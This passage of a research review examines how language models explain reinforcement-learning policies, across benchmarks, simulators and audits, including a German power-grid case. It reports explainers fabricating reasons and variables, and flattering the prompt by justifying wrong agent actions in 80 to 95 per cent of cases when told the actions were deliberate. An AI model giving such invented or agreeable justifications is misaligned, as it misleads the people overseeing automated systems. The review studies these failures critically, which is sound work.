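Gross and Spieker used seven environments. Frozen Lake is a slippery 4×4 grid with holes, and two others are the classic puzzles of ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river and of measuring water with jugs. The remaining four involve delivering an item, trading stocks, scheduling jobs before a deadline and controlling the water level behind a dam. Only Frozen Lake and the river crossing have bottlenecks, so the other five use seven query types instead of ten.

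The three language models have openly available weights: Gemma 3 1B, which is very small, Gemma 4 31B, and Qwen3.5, which reasons step by step before it answers. Each model answered up to 20 cases per query type. A formula selected difficult cases, for example by favoring states where few of the available actions are optimal. The models ran at temperature 0, where they always pick the most probable next word, so each query needed only one run. The table gives the average score in each environment.

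| Environment | Qwen3.5 | Gemma 4 31B | Random answers | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| River crossing | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Water jugs | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| Delivery | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Stock market | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Job shop | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Dam | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| All | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.43 |

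Qwen3.5 did best overall but was only slightly better than random in the job shop, where it found the best action in 25 per cent of cases, against 30 per cent for random answers. Its near-perfect scores came on two puzzles whose solutions are easy to find in print, so the test can't show whether the model worked out those answers or remembered them.

The lowest averages by query type were 0.59 for dead ends and 0.60 for the worst action. These averages include the random answers, and the score expected from chance differs between queries. Half of the sets in the dead-end query contain a dead end, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 0.50, the score Gemma 3 1B got in all seven environments. Qwen3.5 averaged 0.76 on dead ends but 0.88 on the worst action, higher than its 0.79 on the best action, so naming the worst action was difficult mainly for the two Gemma models.

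### How the answers were scored

According to the paper, a probability counts as correct only if it equals V(s), and each score is the fraction of cases passed. The published scores don't fit this rule. Gemma 3 1B scored 0.99 for the probabilities in the delivery task, but with 20 cases the closest possible scores are 0.95 and 1. Random answers to the probability query scored between 0.45 and 0.75, although a random number between 0 and 1 would almost never equal V(s) exactly.

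The scores do fit a more lenient rule, 1 minus the size of the error. Under that rule, a random answer would average 0.5 when the true probability is 0 or 1, and 0.75 when it is one half. A model could also do well by always answering "50 per cent", because the selection formula tends to pick states whose true probability is close to one half. In the job shop and dam environments, random answers scored at least as well on this query as any of the three models. Good scores for probabilities therefore don't show that a model can compute them.

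Answers to ranking queries also seem to receive partial credit, since random orderings scored between 0.42 and 0.77. If the credit is the share of pairs in an acceptable order, the sample reply in the gridworld would get half credit even though it ranks a move into the trap second.

In four environments, every score on the two queries that compare states for promise and safety is also either 0 or 1, even for random answers, which suggests that each query rests on a single case. One answer can then move an environment's average by 0.10 or more. Without these two queries, the overall averages are 0.85 for Qwen3.5, 0.73 for Gemma 4 31B, 0.49 for Gemma 3 1B and 0.47 for random answers. Qwen3.5 still ranks above Gemma 4 31B, but Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, no longer scores below random answers.

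Gross and Spieker also tested whether their formula selects harder cases than random selection does. Across 220 combinations of model, environment and query, scores were lower on the formula's cases than on randomly selected ones in 75, higher in 61 and tied in 84. The effect is modest but statistically significant (p = 0.035). However, 55 of the combinations are for the random answers. Gross and Spieker treat these as unaffected by the choice of cases, but the formula tends to select states with few optimal actions, where a guess is less likely to be right. On the best-action query, it lowered the random score in all seven environments. Part of the effect may therefore come from the lower chance of guessing correctly rather than from the models' abilities. For Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 31B together, the formula lowered 31 scores and raised 31.

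The ranking query may be part of the reason. Its formula rates a state as most difficult when two actions have nearly equal values, so a tie gets the highest rating. The gridworld state above would get that rating because left and right are tied, yet the grader accepts either order. On ranking queries, the formula raised the score in 17 of 28 combinations and lowered it in four.

### Whether a faithful explainer has to pass

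All these queries concern the best possible behaviour in an environment, regardless of what the policy being explained does. Gross and Spieker therefore present passing as necessary but not sufficient for faithful explanation. A model might report every action value correctly and still give the wrong reason for a decision. But they argue that a model that fails has no basis for faithfully explaining any policy in that environment.

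That claim is too strong when the explainer receives the policy's numbers. An explainer can tell that safety counted against overtaking from the sign of the safety term in the car's record, without knowing whether overtaking was optimal. The policy's own numbers may also be wrong, as they were for the agent that walked into a wall, and an explainer can report a mistaken value faithfully without knowing the correct one. The ability that Gross and Spieker test matters for claims that the record doesn't settle, such as "it turned back because the corridor was a dead end".

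Many records only imply the answer, so the explainer has to work it out. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) tests this with a simulated robot that plays a memory game with a user. The robot runs on a *behaviour tree*, a program that checks conditions and triggers actions in a fixed order. The experimenters changed one of the user's traits, for example by reducing attention from 0.8 to 0, and found the first point where the robot behaved differently. They then asked why it had, knowing that the changed trait was the cause.

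An exact search explained the robot's decisions by changing variables in a model of the tree and listing every change that would have reversed the decision. The list included the true cause in all 196 runs where the robot's behaviour changed. Two language models received the same information, including a full log and examples of correct explanations. When the prompt asked for a single reason, phi4 named the true cause in 6 per cent of its explanations and DeepSeek-R1 32B in 45 per cent. When the prompt asked for several reasons, the figures rose to 20 and 53 per cent.

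The comparison favours the search, which returned almost ten reasons per question on average. A fairer measure is whether the model's single reason appeared anywhere on the search's list, and DeepSeek-R1's did 59 per cent of the time. DeepSeek-R1 and phi4 are both small models by 2026 standards, and larger ones might do better. Still, phi4 cited variables that didn't exist in 188 of its 190 single-reason answers, even though its prompt listed all the variables.

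One remedy is to have a program derive the answer first. *Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that simulates many possible futures and records how well each action turned out. The system translates a user's question into logic, evaluates it on the search tree, and gives the result to the language model to put into words. With a GPT model, this raised the factual consistency score from 42 to 72 per cent. That score measures agreement with a reference text the researchers wrote, so it is weaker evidence than a comparison with exact values.

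Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, leave out the logic and give a language model the tree's statistics directly. On Frozen Lake, 15 of 21 explanations mentioned all the required facts, such as the chosen action and its risk. But an explanation can mention a risk without reporting it correctly. The example printed in the paper appears to put the risk of moving down at 34.1 per cent in one paragraph and 78.4 per cent in the next.

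Chess allows a larger test, because programs can check facts about the board exactly and engines can estimate how good a move is. In *Hallucinations on the Board*, Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026) asked language models to explain moves to an intermediate player, with and without access to these tools. They split the commentary into small claims, such as "the queen attacks the bishop on b4", and had a language model check each one with the tools.

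With tools, the share of GPT-5.4's checkable claims that were false fell from 22.0 to 9.2 per cent. Its score for identifying bad moves, which penalizes both missed mistakes and false alarms, rose from 12.5 to 97.6 out of 100. But GPT-5.4 covered only 44 per cent of the ideas that expert annotators considered important, with or without the tools, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's coverage rose from 30 to 57 per cent. Giving an explainer the numbers therefore makes it much more accurate about facts that can be read directly from them, but doesn't reliably help it select what matters.

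The true error rates may be higher, since the checking model missed 21 per cent of a small set of errors that four chess players had all confidently identified. Human commentary also contains such errors. *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation* (2026) describes using an engine to discard annotations that praise blunders before training a model on the rest. Both chess projects use the engine to test whether a comment is true of the position, not whether it gives the player's reason for the move.

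### Exact answers about a particular policy

Model checking can also analyze the policy itself. Once a policy fixes the probability of each action, no choices remain, and the checker can compute what will happen under it. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) applies this to learned policies that sample their actions. It verifies the policies but doesn't grade explanations of them.

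In the gridworld, the answer for a fixed policy can differ greatly from the answer for optimal behaviour. Suppose the policy at (1,3) moves right with probability 0.7 and down with probability 0.3. Its chance of falling into the trap on that move is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.31. The danger D(s) of the same square is 0, because an agent could avoid the trap altogether. The statement "The agent was in no danger there" therefore agrees with the reference for optimal behaviour but is false of this agent. Gross and Spieker note that queries about a fixed policy would fit their method, but they didn't test any.

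When a problem is too large for a model checker, experimenters can run the policy instead. The simplest reference is a record of its actions. *Mental Modeling of Reinforcement Learning Agents by Language Models* (2024) compares language models' judgements about an agent's next action with the action it took. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) scores written rules by how well they reproduce recorded actions. Both measure prediction, and the false battery explanation for the vacuum cleaner would still predict its actions correctly on ordinary evenings.

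In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) reduce this problem by changing the situation and running the policy again. They trained three policies in Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers resources and makes tools. One policy seeks diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking monsters. A language model reads an explanation and derives five predictions from it, each pairing a change to the game state with the action the policy should then take. The score is the share of predictions that match what the policy does.

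Their own system applies similar tests before it answers. If its draft explanation is that the agent made a stone pickaxe to get iron, the system can remove the iron from the game state and check whether the agent still makes the pickaxe. If it does, the system drops or rewrites the claim. The system scored 0.46, compared with 0.17 without the tests and 0.14 for a language model with no tools. Asking the model to reflect on its draft without running the policy gave only 0.18. The system's score probably benefits from checking drafts with the same kind of test that the experimenters use for grading. Even so, more than half of the predictions were wrong.

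Tests on familiar tasks can miss such failures. Kim and colleagues also tested explanations of classifiers trained on well-known data about diabetes, credit and reoffending. The language model with no tools scored 0.74 on these, higher than their system's 0.70, because general knowledge was enough to guess how the classifiers would respond. When they removed each classifier's most important feature and retrained the classifiers, the language model's score on the reoffending data fell from 0.78 to 0.54, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

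## Experiments that vary the evidence given to the explainer

A language model can explain a policy correctly from general knowledge alone if the policy behaves as people expect. To test whether the model uses information about a particular policy, experimenters can change only the evidence in the prompt and keep the question and model the same. That evidence may be the rules of a surrogate, samples of the agent's behaviour, the results of simulated changes, or numbers computed from the policy network.

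### Putting a decision tree's rules in the prompt

The most direct comparison is the search and rescue experiment by Zhang and colleagues, who fitted a decision tree to each robot's behaviour. Their method has three steps:

- Fit the tree with DAgger, an imitation-learning method. A tree that learns only from the agent's own moves has no guidance once a mistake takes it somewhere unfamiliar, so its errors build up. DAgger also collects states that the tree itself reaches and adds the original policy's choices there to the training data.
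- For the move in question, follow the tree from its root to a leaf and list every condition along the way.
- Turn the conditions into short sentences and put them in the prompt, along with a description of the environment, a note on how to read the conditions and three worked examples.

The first step happens once per agent, and the other two happen for every explanation. A path can be long. One worked example has 32 conditions, most of them about where there is no rubble and where the robots are not. The expert who wrote the sample explanation for it relied mainly on the last condition, that room (2, 2) contains rubble. So an explainer that is given the path still has to work out which conditions matter.

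Zhang and colleagues compared this prompt with two others. One replaced the path with a sample of states and the actions the agent took in them. The other gave only the current state and action as evidence of the agent's behaviour.

### Two policies that make the same move

The evidence mattered most in ambiguous states, where two policies would make the same move now but different moves next. The searching robot explores every room first, while the rescuing robot deals with rubble and victims as it finds them. A third robot follows a fixed route and ignores everything else. An expert judged whether GPT-4's explanations identified the robot's hand-written strategy, then whether GPT-4 could use its own explanation to predict the next move. The figures for the searching and rescuing robots come from the ambiguous states.

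| Robot's policy | Measure | Path | Samples | No evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescuing | Strategy | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Rescuing | Next move | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Searching | Strategy | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Searching | Next move | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Fixed route | Strategy | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Fixed route | Next move | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

Without the path, GPT-4 assumed every robot was a rescuer, so it was right fairly often about the rescuing robot and wrong every time about the searching one. Its score of 0.70 with no evidence is therefore a poor measure of its ability to explain policies, because it would have given the same answer whatever the robot was doing.

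Each search and rescue result is based on only 20 explanations. The difference between 18 correct and none is far too large to be chance, but the difference between 0.60 and 0.70 is only two explanations.

From the samples, GPT-4 could often predict the moves of the robot on a fixed route, but it could not explain them. The samples showed that the robot moved north and south, and GPT-4 predicted the next move correctly 65 per cent of the time, more often than it did with the path. But it never identified why the robot moved that way. A test that counted only correct predictions would have ranked the samples first.

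The path also had weaknesses. When given the path, GPT-4 named the specific room a searching robot was heading for in only 35 per cent of ambiguous cases. When a rescuing robot was one step from its goal, predictions of its next move were correct 40 per cent of the time with the path, compared with 75 per cent with samples and 65 per cent with no evidence. The path contains only conditions that bear on the current move, so once the robot has reached the victim, it contains little about where the robot will go next. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding the full current observation to the prompt, but they didn't test this.

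Some of the path's advantage may come from other differences between the prompts. The path was written in plain sentences, while the other two prompts gave each room as a row of ones and zeros, because a full description of a single state took about 1,200 tokens (the word fragments that language models read). Only the search and rescue prompt with the path warned that the agent might not be making optimal decisions, which might lead a model to consider that the agent was not a sensible rescuer. A fairer comparison would include the same warning in all three prompts.

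In a larger test, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o rank the three explanations of each move, one per prompt, by comparing them with a correct explanation that a program had generated. The test included four language models and three environments, and each result covers 100 moves. GPT-4o usually ranked the explanation based on the path first. One exception was the video game Pacman, where all three prompts carried the warning. There, GPT-4o ranked GPT-4's explanation without evidence first in 40 per cent of cases and the one with the path first in 32 per cent.

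All four models are old. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the others are GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Starling, a small open model. A newer model might do better with raw samples, especially since it could read far more of them.

### More evidence, more fabrication

Explanations based on the path contained far fewer fabrications than the others. Surprisingly, samples of behaviour sometimes led to more fabrication than no evidence. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) checked 30 explanations, ten for each type of robot, in an earlier version of the experiment, reported in *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models*. They found the same pattern in the factual errors about the robot on a fixed route, although only five samples fitted in the prompt in that version.

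They suggest that GPT-4 makes cautious, general statements when it has no information about the agent. When it has samples to interpret, it makes more specific claims, and more of these are false. A low rate of fabrication can therefore mean that an explanation contains little information. The explanations written without evidence were also less useful, and in the later experiment the rate of fabrication did not correlate significantly with how well the model predicted the next move.

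### What a surrogate can and cannot support

The explanations can only be as good as the trees. Zhang and colleagues measured how well each tree copied its robot by counting how often the two chose the same action in 5,000 episodes. The trees matched the fixed-route robots every time and the rescuing engineer 96 per cent of the time, but the searching engineer only 83 per cent. Agreement was 78 per cent for Pacman and 75 per cent for a small navigation game.

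The system explains a move only when the tree would have made the same one. This avoids explanations of moves that the tree gets wrong, but the accuracy figures therefore leave out the cases where the tree failed. For a policy that samples its actions, the filter would tend to remove the unlikely ones. The overtaking car stops on one visit in thirteen, and a tree that predicts a single action would predict "overtake" in that state. A passenger who asked why the car had stopped would get no explanation, although the stop is probably the move that most needs explaining.

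Even when the tree predicts the policy's action correctly, it may rely on different features, as in the example of the clock-driven vacuum cleaner. This matters most when the explainer draws conclusions from what the path leaves out. In the 2023 study, a user asked why a medic had ignored a victim in room (2, 2). Because the path didn't mention the victim, GPT-4 inferred that the medic might not have taken the victim into account. That may well be correct for this hand-written policy, but a tree can leave out a feature that the policy uses when a correlated feature gives the same predictions. Zhang and colleagues accept that such explanations aren't guaranteed to match the agent's actual process, and argue that an explanation only needs to be faithful enough to be useful.

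### What people did with the explanations

To test whether the explanations were useful, they recruited 29 people, mostly university students. Participants watched an animation of a robot and predicted its next move, first without an explanation and then with one. The explanation came from GPT-4 given the path, GPT-4 given samples, a template that listed the path's conditions, or a human expert.

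People predicted significantly better with the path explanations than with samples, the template or no explanation. The size of each advantage is less clear, because the paper's main text and appendix match the three odds ratios to different comparisons. In the main text, the odds of a correct prediction with the path were 14.15 times those with samples, 18.14 times those with the template and 4.01 times those with no explanation. The appendix instead gives 14.15 for no explanation, 18.14 for samples and 4.01 for the template.

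The appendix is more likely to be right. Participants made about four times as many predictions without an explanation as with any one kind, so that comparison should have the smallest standard error, and 14.15 has the smallest. If the appendix is right, path explanations would raise the accuracy of someone who was right half the time without help to about 93 per cent. They improved on samples even more than on no explanation, as one would expect if the samples led GPT-4 to describe the wrong strategy. Their smaller advantage over the template would mean that the bare rules already helped somewhat and that GPT-4's prose made them easier to use.

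The experiment found no significant difference between path explanations and the expert's explanations, but only 16 pairs of predictions differed between them, which is too few to show that the two kinds of explanation were equally good.

Participants strongly preferred the path explanations to the template when asked which was more helpful. They had no significant preference between the path explanations and those based on samples, even though they were much worse at predicting the robot's behavior with the latter. In interviews, some said they had noticed that a sample-based explanation didn't fit the robot's strategy but liked it anyway because it could have been true of another robot. These participants clearly valued the explanation for its plausibility despite having seen evidence that it was unfaithful.

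Participants also marked anything in the explanations that they thought was false or illogical. Their marks were not significantly associated with the actual fabrications, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that people cannot reliably detect fabrication. The estimate is too imprecise to support so firm a conclusion. The odds ratio was 1.62, and its standard error implies a 95 per cent interval from about 0.26 to 10, so participants could have been fairly good at spotting fabrications or worse than chance. The result still gives designers a reason not to rely on readers to catch errors.

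### Letting the explainer question a simulator

In these experiments the researchers chose the evidence, but a system called AXIS lets the explainer look for its own. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues built AXIS for simulated traffic, where one car's manoeuvre often depends on what other cars are doing (*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, 2026).

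The language model receives a question such as "Why did vehicle 0 change lanes left?" and a record of the traffic so far. It can send the simulator four kinds of command: remove a vehicle, add one, make a vehicle do something else from a given moment, or look up what a vehicle was doing. The simulator runs the changed scene, and the cars' own planning programs control everything the command doesn't change. It returns the new movements and the reward of the car in question, split into components. The model drafts an explanation, can send another command, and writes its final answer after at most ten rounds.

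In one scenario, a car cuts in ahead of vehicle 0 and brakes for a right turn, and vehicle 0 moves to the left lane to avoid slowing down. Without the simulator, GPT-4.1 wrote that the other car had moved ahead and created space for vehicle 0 to change lanes, which treats the car as helping vehicle 0 when it was in the way. With the simulator, GPT-4.1 gave the correct cause. The simulator lets a model remove the other car, in which case vehicle 0 stays in its lane, or force vehicle 0 to stay behind the other car, in which case safety and efficiency get worse.

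This is a counterfactual test of the policy itself, so it avoids the main weakness of a surrogate.

Gyevnár and colleagues tested five language models on ten scenarios, with up to three questions about each. Another language model, Claude 3.5, judged the explanations in place of human participants. It scored the correctness of each explanation from 1 to 5 by comparing it with one written by an expert. It also tried to predict the car's goal and next action from the explanation. Each entry gives the result without the simulator, then with it.

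| Model | Correctness | Goal predicted | Next action predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 0.59 → 0.73 | 0.59 → 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 0.50 → 0.73 | 0.59 → 0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 0.45 → 0.64 | 0.27 → 0.64 |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 0.55 → 0.68 | 0.59 → 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.59 → 0.50 |

The paper's headline gains of at least 7.7 per cent in correctness and 23 per cent in goal prediction are relative to the score without the simulator, and the absolute changes are modest. The published fractions are consistent with 22 questions per model, so the four models that improved at goal prediction gained between three and five correct answers each. Across all five models, the judge predicted 72 of 110 goals correctly from explanations written with the simulator and 57 from those written without it. With no explanation,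 the judge was right 56 per cent of the time, so the explanations written without the simulator did not help it. Next-action prediction improved for two models and got worse for three.

The correctness scores also favour AXIS because of how the researchers selected the explanations. AXIS drafts an explanation in every round, about five per question, and the table uses the draft with the best combined score for correctness and the judge's preference. The models without the simulator had one attempt. Picking the best of five drafts would raise the average score even if the simulator contributed nothing. The goal prediction scores are less affected because the researchers didn't use them to select drafts.

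A second experiment varied the description of the traffic. For three scenarios, Gyevnár and colleagues used Shapley values to divide the correctness score among the parts of the prompt. Named manoeuvres, such as "change left" or "stop", helped both GPT-4.1 and Llama. GPT-4.1 made better use of the cars' positions and speeds, while Llama made better use of their acceleration and steering. More data therefore doesn't help every explainer equally, and the same facts may be more useful as a named manoeuvre than as numbers.

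AXIS failed when drivers behaved irrationally. The models appeared to treat every vehicle as obeying the rules of the road, so they never used the simulator to test what would happen if one didn't. GPT-4's explanations of the rescue robots had relied on a similar assumption, but the researchers could correct it by putting the path in the prompt. An explainer that chooses its own tests may never run the one that would show it was wrong. The models also handled hidden vehicles poorly. Although the prompt mentioned that some might be present, the models either overlooked them or treated all the other vehicles as hidden.

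More rounds didn't always raise scores. Llama's scores fell in the seventh round, when it tended to remove a vehicle unrelated to its earlier questions and then base its explanation only on that result. They mostly recovered in the next round.

Each command also runs only one simulation. If a policy samples its actions, a car may behave differently after a change purely by chance. The overtaking car does something other than overtake on 45 per cent of visits, so removing a distant cyclist might appear to stop it overtaking when the cyclist had no effect. Repeating the simulation with and without the change would solve this by comparing probabilities instead of single outcomes.

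### Summaries of a whole policy

Users may also want to know how an agent behaves in general. In *From Actions to Words*, Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026) give a language model a long written record of an agent's behaviour and ask it to summarize the agent's strategy. A program writes the record, describing what the agent could see, what it did and what reward it received at each step. The record covers 50 episodes for small grid worlds and five for the survival game Crafter. Even one Crafter episode can be too long for the prompt, so GPT-4 Turbo summarizes the record in pieces and then summarizes the summaries.

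The system generates several candidate summaries and picks one that is a middling distance from their average meaning. This guards against an unusual summary, but it doesn't remove a mistake that all the candidates share, because it compares them only with each other.

The experts, graduate students who had trained such agents, watched two minutes of video per agent and wrote their own summaries. The researchers then split all the summaries into individual claims. On average, GPT-4 Turbo's summaries covered 84 per cent of the experts' points, and the experts supported 84 per cent of its claims, with half credit for partial matches. Every expert rejected the claim that an agent "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles", which behaviour cannot show even if the agent avoids walls.

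One agent allows a stricter check because the researchers had limited its view to a 3×3 area. The summary correctly stated that the agent's immediate field of vision heavily influenced its decisions. The explainer had good evidence for this, since the record described only what the agent could see.

The random agent in Crafter gave every action the same probability in every state. The summary instead described an agent with a poor survival strategy that tried to craft things without understanding what they required and failed to learn from its mistakes. It also reported that the agent often did nothing, although doing nothing was no more likely than any other action. The experts supported 93 per cent of the claims in this summary, the highest figure for any agent. They had judged the claims against the agent's behaviour, which did look incompetent. Anyone with the action probabilities would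 have seen that the agent had no strategy.

In a separate study with 192 participants, 75.5 per cent preferred the written summaries to a video of selected highlights, a standard alternative. Participants then used either a summary or a highlights video to pick the right agent from three short clips. Both groups did better than chance, with no significant difference between them. For the short-sighted agent, those who read the summary were more confident in their choice, but not significantly more accurate.

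### Figures from the policy network

Unlike the systems above, *TalkToAgent* (2025) examines the inside of the policy, and its evidence is the closest of any here to a policy's own numbers. It explains a controller that sets the voltages of two pumps in a system of four connected water tanks to keep the two lower tanks at target levels. It uses five copies of a language model. One chooses an analysis to suit the user's question, one explains the result, and the other three write, check and repair any code the analysis needs.

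Three kinds of analysis are available:

- *Attributions* show how much each water level and each error contributed to a pump's voltage. The method, DeepSHAP, works through the policy network layer by layer and compares the current input with an average one.
- *Expected outcomes* split the future reward by component and by time. The language model rewrites the reward function so that it returns separate scores for the two tanks and for abrupt changes in voltage, and a simulation then adds up each score.
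- *Counterfactuals* show what would happen with a different voltage, a different style of control or a different controller.

The attributions showed that the voltage of pump 1 depended mainly on the error in tank 2, and the voltage of pump 2 mainly on the error in tank 1. Each pump feeds more than one tank, so the obvious explanation, that a pump responds to the tank with the same number, would have been wrong.

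The other two analyses reflect the policy less directly than they appear to. The reward breakdown comes from a simulation of the most probable future, whereas an action value averages over all possible futures. The breakdown also covers only the task's rewards, so it omits the bonus for unpredictable choices that the training method, soft actor-critic, adds to the value.

When a user asks about a "more conservative" controller, the system smooths the recorded voltages:

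new voltage = previous new voltage + α × (recorded voltage − previous new voltage)

With α at 0.3, a jump from 2 to 4 volts becomes a rise to 2.6, then to 3.02, and so on towards 4. The simulation can show what the smoother voltages would do to the tanks, but not what a controller trained to be cautious would do, because such a controller would respond to the new water levels as they arose.

The experiments mainly tested whether the system chose the right analysis. On 90 questions prepared by the researchers, GPT-4.1 did so 97.5 per cent of the time with a few examples in its prompt and 96.6 per cent without them. GPT-4.1 nano, a much smaller model, chose correctly 88.7 per cent of the time with examples and 85.0 per cent without. GPT-4.1 also always filled in the details of the analysis, such as the time and voltage, correctly.

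These are good results for question understanding, but they don't show that the explanations are faithful. The explaining model receives the results as plots and describes them in words. The researchers assessed its text only by reading examples and didn't count how many of its statements matched the plots. That check matters for any attempt to turn numeric attributions into prose.

### Which evidence includes the policy's probabilities

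None of these systems gives the explainer the probability of each action.

| Source of evidence | What the explainer receives | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree (Zhang and colleagues) | Conditions that lead to one predicted action | A surrogate |
| Samples (Zhang and colleagues) | A few states with the actions taken | Behaviour |
| Simulator (Gyevnár and colleagues) | Movements and rewards after a chosen change | Behaviour under altered conditions |
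| Written record (Admoni and colleagues) | Observations, actions and rewards over whole episodes | Behaviour |
| *TalkToAgent* | Attributions for the chosen voltages, and simulated rewards | The policy network and simulated behaviour |

Probabilities can be estimated from behaviour, but only with many observations. Suppose an explainer sees five visits by the overtaking car to the same state. The car is 1.5 times as likely to overtake as to follow, but in about 28 per cent of such samples it follows more often than it overtakes. An explainer that relied on one of these samples would describe the driver as cautious. Even after 100 visits, the observed share of overtaking would typically be off by five percentage points, and most agents rarely return to exactly the same state.

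When an agent belongs to someone else, its behaviour may be the only evidence available, but the researchers had the water tank controller's network itself. A policy trained with soft actor-critic outputs a probability density over a range of voltages, then samples one. Adding that density to the prompt would let the explainer distinguish a voltage that the policy strongly favoured from one that it happened to draw.

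## Why explainers give reasons the policy did not have

An explainer that lacks the action probabilities has to get its reasons from somewhere else, and one that has them can still misreport them. The same false sentence can have several causes. Suppose an explainer writes that the automated car overtook the lorry because overtaking was safer. It may never have received the safety term. It may have assumed that cars usually put safety first. The question "Why did it overtake?" may have prompted it to produce a reason in favour of overtaking. It may have treated a probability of 0.55 as a decisive reason. Or it may have had the safety figures and missed a minus sign.

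Each cause needs its own test.

| Candidate cause | Test | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| The explainer never receives the deciding quantities | Add them to the prompt and change nothing else | The false reasons disappear |
| It fills gaps with typical behaviour | Compare an ordinary policy with an unusual one, using equally detailed records | The errors are mostly about the unusual policy |
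| The request presupposes a sensible action | Ask whether the action was justified instead of why the agent chose it | The explainer stops defending bad actions |
| It retells a probability as a definite reason | Let a policy act many times in one state, and supply the same probabilities each time | The reason changes with the random draw |
| It misreads the supplied numbers | Compare the text with the prompt | The text contradicts a figure in the prompt |

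The first two causes often act together, because an explainer can assume typical behaviour when a quantity is missing from the record. The missing quantity doesn't by itself produce a false reason, since the explainer could reply that the record doesn't show why the agent acted. If it assumes typical behaviour instead, its explanation will be right only when the policy happens to be typical.

### An audit on German grid data

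Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026), in *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, audited explainers attached to an agent that follows electricity demand in Germany. Each hour, the agent receives a demand reading and updates its belief about the level, trend and volatility. It then raises generation, lowers it or leaves it unchanged, in steps of up to 5 megawatts (MW). It chooses by expected free energy, a score that active inference agents try to keep low.

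The explainer was GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus or a Gemini model. Its prompt contained the agent's previous belief, the new reading, the updated belief, the forecast for the next hour, the gap between that forecast and the belief the agent expected to hold next, and a label such as "decrease_generation". The instructions were to explain in one sentence why the agent chose the action, and they included the line "Focus on the practical grid implications, not the math."

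The explainer's input did not include the expected free energy of any action, the agent's uncertainty, or the size of the change in generation. The explainer could accurately report the agent's beliefs about demand, but any reason it gave for the agent preferring one action to another was a guess.

In the first test, Raval and colleagues added 600 MW to every demand reading for ten hours. The agent's belief gradually drifted from the truth, and by the tenth hour it was 490 MW too high, about 0.9 per cent of the grid's capacity. None of the 30 explanations, ten from each model, mentioned a discrepancy, called the reading suspect or recommended a second check. In the tenth hour, GPT-4o wrote that observed demand of 52,780 MW was slightly above the forecast of 52,300 MW and that the agent had increased generation "to close the supply gap".

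This was a failure of oversight more than of faithfulness. The agent did act on the false reading, so an explanation that cites it is correct about that part of the decision. The problem with GPT-4o's sentence is the purpose it gives, because the prompt contained no figure for supply and a step of at most 5 MW could not close a gap of 480 MW. GPT-4o couldn't have known that the step was too small, because it saw only the label.

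It is also unclear whether the explainers could have noticed the shift. Raval and colleagues chose 600 MW because it was about one and a half times the agent's usual error. But each prompt covered a single hour, and from the second hour onwards the previous belief had moved too. In another of the paper's examples, demand rises by 1,080 MW in an hour without any interference, so a jump of 600 MW would not have looked strange. Raval and colleagues tested only one size of shift and didn't run a simple statistical detector on the same readings. The zero would show a weakness in the explainers if such a detector had caught the shift easily, but would be little evidence about them if it had missed the shift too.

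### Explanations of wrong actions

The second test addresses invented reasons more directly. For each model, Raval and colleagues picked 20 hours in which the agent's action was wrong, and added to the prompt that the agent had chosen the action deliberately. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified the wrong action in 16 of 20 cases (80 per cent), and Gemini in 19 (95 per cent). With so few cases, the difference between the models could be due to chance.

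The justifications followed three patterns: the agent was being careful about costs, smoothing out demand or following the forecast. The prompt doesn't mention costs, so the first reason was a fabrication whether or not the action was wrong.

Raval and colleagues report that the explanations cited the supplied figures correctly and failed only in evaluating the action, but their published example doesn't fit this description well. The latest demand reading was 49,840 MW, the forecast for the next hour was 50,210 MW, and the agent lowered generation. Claude 3 Opus explained that the agent was "Anticipating a softer next-hour load relative to current generation". This contradicts the forecast if "softer" means lower than current demand, and it relies on a figure that the prompt didn't contain if "softer" means lower than current generation.

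The definition of a wrong action is also hard to interpret. The paper counts an action as wrong if it went in the opposite direction to the next hour's change in demand and an action in the other direction had a lower expected free energy. But the paper describes the agent as choosing actions to minimize expected free energy, in which case no action with a lower expected free energy should have been available. The agent may have sampled its actions, as active inference agents often do. If so, a faithful explanation would have had to mention chance, and nothing in the prompt indicated that chance was involved.

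Several other limits affect the rates of 80 to 95 per cent:

- The prompt leaned towards agreement. Raval and colleagues didn't test a neutral question, such as whether the action was consistent with the observed state, and they describe their rates as upper bounds.
- They wrote down the definition of a wrong action after the experiment, and their logs don't show how they selected the 20 cases. All the cases came from a period of about eight days.
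- Explanations were imperfect even in normal conditions, where Claude 3 Opus scored 78.0 per cent for quality and GPT-4o 66.3 per cent. The wrong actions may have fallen in hours that were difficult to explain anyway.
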